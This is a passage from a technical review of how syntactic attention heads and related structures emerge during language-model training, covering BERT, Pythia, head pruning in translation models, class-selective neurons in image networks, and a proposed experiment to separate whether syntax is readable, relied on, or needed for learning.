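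They trained small next-word models on web text for 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. For each BLiMP pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains both the changed word and the context needed to judge it, such as "this sketch". A pair counted as exposed if the phrase from either sentence appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. In the main model, which has 60 million weights and was trained with three seeds, exposed pairs reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps before unexposed pairs on five sets of BLiMP tests. In most runs, this lag was larger than the lag from randomly dividing the same pairs into groups of the same sizes.

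The five sets are not a representative sample of BLiMP. Muckatira and colleagues excluded sets on which the model succeeded too early, never did well or had too few exposed pairs. Of the six that remained, one showed no lag, and they left it out of the main analysis.

The lag is convincing, but memorization of exact phrases is only one possible cause. Phrases that appear in a limited amount of text tend to contain common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first. The random divisions match the groups in size but not in word frequency. Phrases also count as exposed if they appear anywhere in the training window, so the model may have first seen some of them after it already judged them correctly. A better comparison would match the two groups for word frequency and count a phrase as exposed only if it appeared before the checkpoint being tested.

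The study also tracks the log difference between the two sentences of each pair. The values below are for one set of tests on determiner-noun agreement.

| Step | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log difference | −2.34 | −1.61 | −0.82 | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Accuracy | 17% | 28% | 44% | 70% | 72% |
| Training loss | 6.78 | 6.12 | 5.59 | 5.44 | 4.91 |

The log difference improves by about 0.7 to 1.0 every 100 steps until step 500, so accuracy rises quickly without any obvious jump in the underlying preference. The training loss also declines fairly smoothly.

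As unexposed pairs improved, attention from the changed word to its relevant context became concentrated in a few heads. For "this sketch", the attention of one head in layer 2 from the noun to the determiner rose by about 0.8, on a scale where 1 is all of a word's attention. For subject-verb agreement, the largest increases were 0.35 and 0.63, in later layers. Many other heads attended less to the relevant word than before.

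These increases cannot directly explain the better choice between "sketch" and "sketches". The model assigns both probabilities at the position of "this", before it has processed either noun. Attention from "sketch" back to "this" can affect only the predictions for later words, and in "Raymond is selling this sketch" only the full stop follows. The same head may do something useful at other positions, but Muckatira and colleagues did not remove any heads to test this. Their attention results show that heads specialize during the same period, but not that this specialization produces the grammatical ability.

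### Heads that resolve ambiguous words

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, November 2025) tested the effect of removing attention heads at different points in training. The study used ambiguous nouns such as "lamb", which means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". Telling these senses apart is mainly a question of meaning, but the word that helps, "marinated" or "friendly", is also a grammatical dependent of the noun.

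Human raters had judged how closely related the noun's meanings were in 504 pairs of sentences. Rivière and Trott measured how much of the variation in those ratings the model's vectors for the noun could explain. Because "lamb" comes after "marinated", attention from "lamb" to "marinated" can affect the result directly.

Performance shifts markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000 across the Pythia family. Performance in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, is close to its final value of 15% by step 2,000, while larger models continue to improve. Two heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M increase their attention to the disambiguating word at around the same time. One mostly attends to the word immediately before. In "friendly sort of lamb", it attends to "of", while the other still attends to "friendly".

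Rivière and Trott disabled heads by setting their query and key transformations to zero, which makes a head attend equally to all the words available to it. Disabling the head that finds "friendly" did more harm early in training, while disabling the one that looks at the previous word did more harm later. They call this shift "passing the baton". Testing only one checkpoint would therefore have been misleading about how much each head contributes over training. Disabling other heads in the same layer did less damage.

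In Pythia-410M, the effect of disabling the selected heads was about 30 times smaller, and in the final layer it was mostly indistinguishable from that of disabling other heads. Larger models probably have several heads that can perform the same function. Across nine other seeds of Pythia-14M, the change always happened at about the same time, but the most attentive head was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

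### Order, persistence and suddenness

Three of these studies use Pythia, so their results can be put on one timeline using its rate of about 2.1 million tokens per step.

| Change in Pythia | Approximate steps | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| UAS rises | 250 | 0.5 |
| Induction heads form | 500–1,000 | 1–2 |
| Agreement between subject and verb becomes accurate | 1,000–2,000 | 2–4 |
| Ambiguous nouns become easier to distinguish | 1,000–2,000 | 2–4 |

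The order looks like the one in BERT, where syntactic attention also comes before grammatical ability. But a head can raise UAS without helping the model choose a verb, and for the heads that carry number, the order is unknown. Yao and colleagues identify these heads using measures that divide by the agreement gap. That gap is close to zero before the model learns agreement, so the measures are unreliable just when an early form of the circuit might exist. They can first rank the heads at step 1,000, and by then two heads already have substantial effects. The early circuit also involves hundreds of neurons, and the compact version appears only after the model has learned agreement.

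In Pythia-1b, agreement remains accurate even as one head replaces another, so the ability is much more stable than the heads that produce it. The same could happen in BERT without showing up in UAS, which is computed from whichever heads are best at each checkpoint. A flat UAS curve after the structure onset shows that some heads still follow grammatical links, but they may not be the same heads throughout.

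Suddenness is harder to compare. The rise in UAS in the two-layer model looks abrupt on a logarithmic scale, but it takes up to about 12,000 steps, with only one checkpoint in between. Pythia learns agreement within 2% of its training, a small share of the run but still about 2 billion tokens. Heads in Pythia-1b are replaced gradually, over tens of thousands of steps. The small models of Muckatira and colleagues learn several kinds of agreement while their training loss falls without a plateau and steep drop like BERT's. Heads therefore specialize early in next-word models, as they do in BERT, but these studies do not show that a sudden drop in overall loss accompanies this specialization.

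## What training evidence adds to probing about the use of syntax

The statement that a language model uses syntax can mean at least three things:

- Syntax is readable from the model. Someone with a grammatical analysis can recover it from the attention weights or the vectors.
- The finished model relies on syntax. Its predictions get worse if syntactic information no longer reaches them.
- The model needed syntax in order to learn. Without it, training would not have produced the same abilities.

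Each of these claims could in principle be true without the others, so each needs its own kind of evidence. A model might rely on syntactic heads even though it would have found another solution if training had blocked them. It might also have depended on heads early in training that no longer affect its predictions.

| Evidence | Claim it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the attention of a finished model, or training a parser on it | Syntax is readable | The structure may be a by-product |
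| Removing heads from a finished model | The finished model relies on the heads | Damage may come from brittleness, and spare heads may hide real reliance |
| Suppressing the structure during training | The model needs the structure in order to learn | The penalty may also affect something else |

### By-products and leftovers

UAS shows that syntax can be read from a model's attention, but not whether the model uses it. Chen and colleagues borrow the word "spandrel" from evolutionary biology, where it means a trait that looks essential but arose as a side effect of something else. The human chin is a possible example. Syntactic heads could be spandrels if training favours attention between words that predict each other well. Grammatically linked words often predict each other well, so UAS would rise even if nothing later in the network used the grammatical link.

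Naomi Saphra makes the general argument in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), an essay about researchers who study only the final state of a model. One of her examples is the claim that models represent sentences hierarchically, based on the finding that words close together in the syntax tree have similar vectors. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", the vectors for "football" and "match" might be similar because the words are grammatically linked or just because they often occur together, and the final vectors are consistent with both explanations.

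A structure can also be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it once had a function and lost it. Saphra thinks this is plausible in language models because they work so differently early and late in training. She accepts that studying a finished model can support simple claims, for example that certain neurons respond to a certain property. But showing that the property can be read from those neurons doesn't establish whether the model relies on it.

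### Removing heads from a finished model

A direct way to test whether a model relies on certain heads is to remove them. Voita, Talbot and colleagues did this in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) with models that translate English into Russian. They studied the 48 attention heads in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence. They found heads that attend to an adjacent word, heads that follow a grammatical relation, and one head in the first layer that attends to the rarest words. They counted a head as syntactic if its accuracy on a relation was at least 10% higher than that of always guessing the word at the most common offset for that relation.

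They then multiplied the output of each head by an adjustable gate and continued training with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} P(\text{gate } h \text{ is open})$$

Each open head adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so training tends to close a head unless closing it would raise the translation loss by more than $\lambda$. The rest of the encoder could adapt as gates closed, but the researchers froze the decoder, which produces the Russian translation, so that it could not compensate for the missing heads.

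Most heads could be removed with little loss in translation quality. On one dataset, removing 38 of the 48 lowered the score by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 points. The positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. When few heads remained, some functions moved to other heads, and heads that had attended to a neighbouring word began to track grammatical relations as well.

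Voita and colleagues measured which heads survived pruning when the encoder could adapt, not the loss from removing the syntactic heads as a group. Their study therefore doesn't quite show that pruning syntactic heads does more damage than pruning others, which is what Chen and colleagues cite it for. The survival of syntactic heads suggests that attending to grammatical partners is useful for translation, whichever head does it. The evidence for syntax in particular is weaker, because positional heads survived too and BLEU does not test grammar. The models were also trained to translate, unlike BERT.

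Most removal experiments do not let the model adapt afterward, and their results can overstate or understate how much it relies on the removed part. Suppose that a head formed early in training adds 3 to the score of every plural verb, and that later training leaves the head in place but produces neurons that subtract 3. Removing the head and the neurons together would change nothing, but removing the head alone leaves the −3 and ruins the predictions. Chen and colleagues describe this as one reason why damage does not prove reliance. Another is that later layers receive vectors unlike any they met in training, and a brittle network may fail on those regardless of what the head did.

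Redundancy can cause the opposite error. If two heads both link verbs to their subjects, removing either one may do no harm, and an experimenter who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the link. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) reviews evidence that a head's effect depends on the heads around it.

Pruning works best when each head has a distinct role. Sagitova and colleagues tried it in their solvable model, where they knew how many hidden features the heads had to learn. When the attention formula made heads specialize strongly, the researchers could remove all but about one head per feature without much loss. For example, with eight heads and three features, about five heads can be removed. In BERT, nobody knows the number of features in advance, and one relation may need several heads.

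Voita and colleagues also compared the heads a trained model uses with the heads a model needs while learning. They pruned heads throughout the model, including the decoder, and then trained new models from random weights with exactly the same heads in each layer as the pruned models.

| Dataset | Heads, out of 144 | BLEU, pruned after training | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (full model 29.6) | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
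| | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles (full model 32.4) | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The pruned models do better in every row, by up to half a point. This suggests that heads a finished model does not need can still help it learn. Some of the gap may come from the extra training involved in pruning, but the result is a reason not to assume a head is useless because removing it does no harm.

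### What training can show

In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra describes a case from her own work in which she needed the training history to choose between two explanations. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers from many seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that handled new data differently. The runs might have become trapped in different regions of weight space, or one cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. Earlier checkpoints showed that some models moved to the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, so at least some runs were trapped.

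Saphra later put the principle more strongly to Quanta Magazine, adapting a famous line about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." This overstates what observing training can show by itself, since a common cause could also explain the order of events in BERT. In her essay, Saphra writes that causal claims require interventions.

Suppressing a structure during training avoids the main weakness of removing it at the end. The rest of the network never adapts to the structure, so its absence breaks nothing, and the model has all of training to find another solution. A lasting failure is better evidence that the model depends on the structure than a failure straight after removal. The suppressed BERT models were still well behind on BLiMP at step 300,000. Damage from sudden removal cannot explain this result, but a side effect of the penalty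 still could.

Permanent suppression also leaves it unclear when syntactic heads matter, because a fully suppressed model lacks them both during training and during testing. Unless side effects explain its low score, the heads matter in at least one of these stages, but the score doesn't show which.

### Twenty-five models and no correlation

Before intervening, Chen and colleagues checked whether natural variation between models pointed to a role for syntactic attention. They compared the 25 finished MultiBERTs and found that models with higher UAS had neither lower loss nor higher BLiMP accuracy. They report $R^2$ values of −2821 for loss and −317 for BLiMP, which cannot be ordinary measures of correlation. The usual definition is

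$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the score of model $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the score that the fitted line predicts, and $\bar y$ is the average score. An ordinary least-squares line can always be flat at the average, which makes the two sums equal and gives 0. The fitting procedure picks the best line, so on the data used to fit it, $R^2$ must lie between 0 and 1. A value of −2821 means that the squared errors were 2,822 times as large as those from guessing the average every time.

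The paper does not explain the calculation, but forcing the line through the origin can produce such numbers. Take three invented models with UAS of 0.36, 0.40 and 0.44 and BLiMP accuracy of 0.83, 0.84 and 0.83. The ordinary fit is a flat line, with an $R^2$ of 0. The best line through the origin predicts 0.75, 0.83 and 0.91, because it has to rise with UAS, and its $R^2$ is −207. Large negative values can also come from fitting a line to one set of models and scoring it on another. In either case, $R^2$ is so negative because the line predicts badly, and its size is almost no evidence of how closely UAS and BLiMP accuracy are related.

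The plots are more useful, and they show no clear trend. But 25 models are enough to detect only a fairly strong relationship. With that many points, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level, and if the true correlation were 0.3, the result would not reach significance about 70% of the time.

The models are also very similar. All of them presumably have syntactic heads, and their BLiMP scores differ by only about a point. The promoted models gave tentative evidence that grammar requires only a threshold amount of syntactic attention. If so, and if every model is above that threshold, the remaining differences in UAS would not affect BLiMP scores, even though removing syntactic attention altogether might lower them drastically.

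The comparison suggests that UAS is a poor way to rank normally trained BERT models by grammatical ability. It also suggests that an increase in UAS doesn't always bring a similar increase in BLiMP accuracy. It is not evidence that BERT could do without the heads, because it includes no model that lacks them.

### Class-selective neurons in image models

Suppression during training doesn't always show that an interpretable structure is valuable. In networks that classify images, many neurons respond much more strongly to one class, such as dogs, than to the rest. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need this. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their measure of selectivity is

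$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a neuron's average response to its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average response to the others. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The researchers added the network's average selectivity to the training loss, as a penalty or a reward. The syntactic regularizer has the same design, and Matthew Leavitt worked on both studies.

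In ResNet18, an 18-layer network, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.6% to 53.6%. A penalty three times as strong reduced selectivity to 0.12, with accuracy about the same as without a penalty. Only stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at the strongest. These results come from 20 seeds per setting, compared with three in the BERT experiment.

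Because a network could satisfy the penalty by spreading a preference for dogs across many slightly selective neurons, Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum fell too as the penalty increased. Chen and colleagues describe no comparable check on their suppressed BERT. They could train a parser on the attention weights of all its heads together, as Clark and colleagues did for ordinary BERT. If the parser still found most grammatical parents, the penalty would have dispersed the syntax without removing it.

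Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, added the dimension of time. They trained ResNet-50, a larger network, for 90 passes through ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the early and middle layers, selectivity shot up during the first pass and fell back over the next few. The team then varied when the penalty began:

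| Penalty on selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | Clearly lower throughout |
| From the start, lifted after a few passes | Slow recovery, over more than 20 passes |
| From the end of the first pass or later | Almost none |

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the network needs class-selective neurons at the very beginning of training, and that those in the finished network are vestigial. Their evidence is that silencing the selective neurons did more damage early in training than later.

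There is strong evidence that the finished network does not need much selectivity in these layers, since a heavy penalty on selectivity from the second pass onward hardly mattered. The evidence that the network needs selectivity early in training is weaker. At every stage, silencing randomly chosen neurons did more damage than silencing the selective ones, so the selective neurons are important early only compared with their own later role. The penalty may also have been too large to isolate the effect of selectivity. At an average selectivity of 0.3, the strength used in the main experiment would add 6 to the loss, almost as much as the total loss of 6.9 from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. A term that large could disrupt a network with random weights for reasons unrelated to selectivity. At a twentieth of that strength, a penalty from the start made little difference.

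### From "needed to learn" to "used now"

Chen and colleagues always applied their penalty to suppress syntactic heads from the first step of BERT's training, so the existing runs cannot show whether BERT still needs those heads after it has learned grammar.

A finished model might not rely on the syntactic attention heads that mattered early in training. The heads could help the model learn which words belong together only until other components encode the same information. Yao and colleagues found that agreement in next-word models stays accurate while the heads that carry it change, so a head's early importance is a poor guide to whether the finished model relies on it. Their results also show why "the heads" is ambiguous, since a model can stop relying on one particular head and still rely on syntactic attention if another head has taken over.

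Suppressing syntactic attention does not fully establish that BERT needs it to learn grammar, because the strategy BERT adopts instead may itself make grammar harder to learn. A low BLiMP score would then reflect both the lack of syntactic attention and the effect of the alternative strategy.

### An experiment that would separate the claims

Removing heads at successive checkpoints, in both normal and suppressed training runs, would test both whether the model relies on the heads and whether it needs them. Rivière and Trott removed heads throughout normal training to study ambiguous nouns in next-word models, and Ranadive and colleagues combined silencing with suppression in image models. To study syntax in BERT, the experimenter would use one set of sentences to choose the best heads for each syntactic relation, then measure BLiMP accuracy with and without those heads at each checkpoint.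 The pattern of results would depend on the role the heads play.

| Role of the syntactic heads | Removal soon after they form | Removal at the end | Suppression throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to learn and still used | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss |
| Scaffolding that other parts replace | Large loss | Small loss | Large loss |
| Used, but the model could learn another way | Large loss | Large loss | Small loss |
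| By-product | Small loss | Small loss | Small loss |
| By-product, but the penalty has side effects | Small loss | Small loss | Large loss |

The existing BERT results fill in only the last column, where they show a large loss. Three of the five rows are consistent with that result, including one in which the heads do nothing useful.

At each checkpoint, the experimenter should test the effect of removing the heads chosen just after the structure onset and, separately, the heads that are best at that checkpoint. If removing the original heads stops mattering but removing the current best ones still matters, the model has moved the function to other heads and still relies on syntactic attention. Removing heads in groups would reduce the effect of redundancy. Replacing a head's output with its average over many sentences, rather than with zero, would give later layers input closer to what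 they normally receive.

The suppressed runs would also provide a baseline for the removals. If they start from the same random weights as the normal runs, one can remove the corresponding heads from them, where no syntactic structure has formed. Any drop in BLiMP scores would show the effect of losing that many heads in those layers. Removing an equal number of positional heads from the normal runs would give a second comparison, which matters because the original penalty probably affected those heads too.

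A leftover head could still look like one in use, because removing it also does damage if other parts of the model have learned to cancel its signal. Training the model further with the heads disabled might distinguish the two cases. The model should recover faster if it only has to unlearn the cancelling signal than if it has to find a new way to identify subjects and objects. A gentler version of the test would start penalizing syntactic attention late in training, as Ranadive and colleagues did with selectivity.

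Researchers could do part of this work without new training, because five of the MultiBERTs have public checkpoints from after their syntactic heads form. They could use these to measure whether removing those heads does less damage as training continues. The part on models trained with syntactic attention suppressed would need new runs or the saved checkpoints from the original runs.
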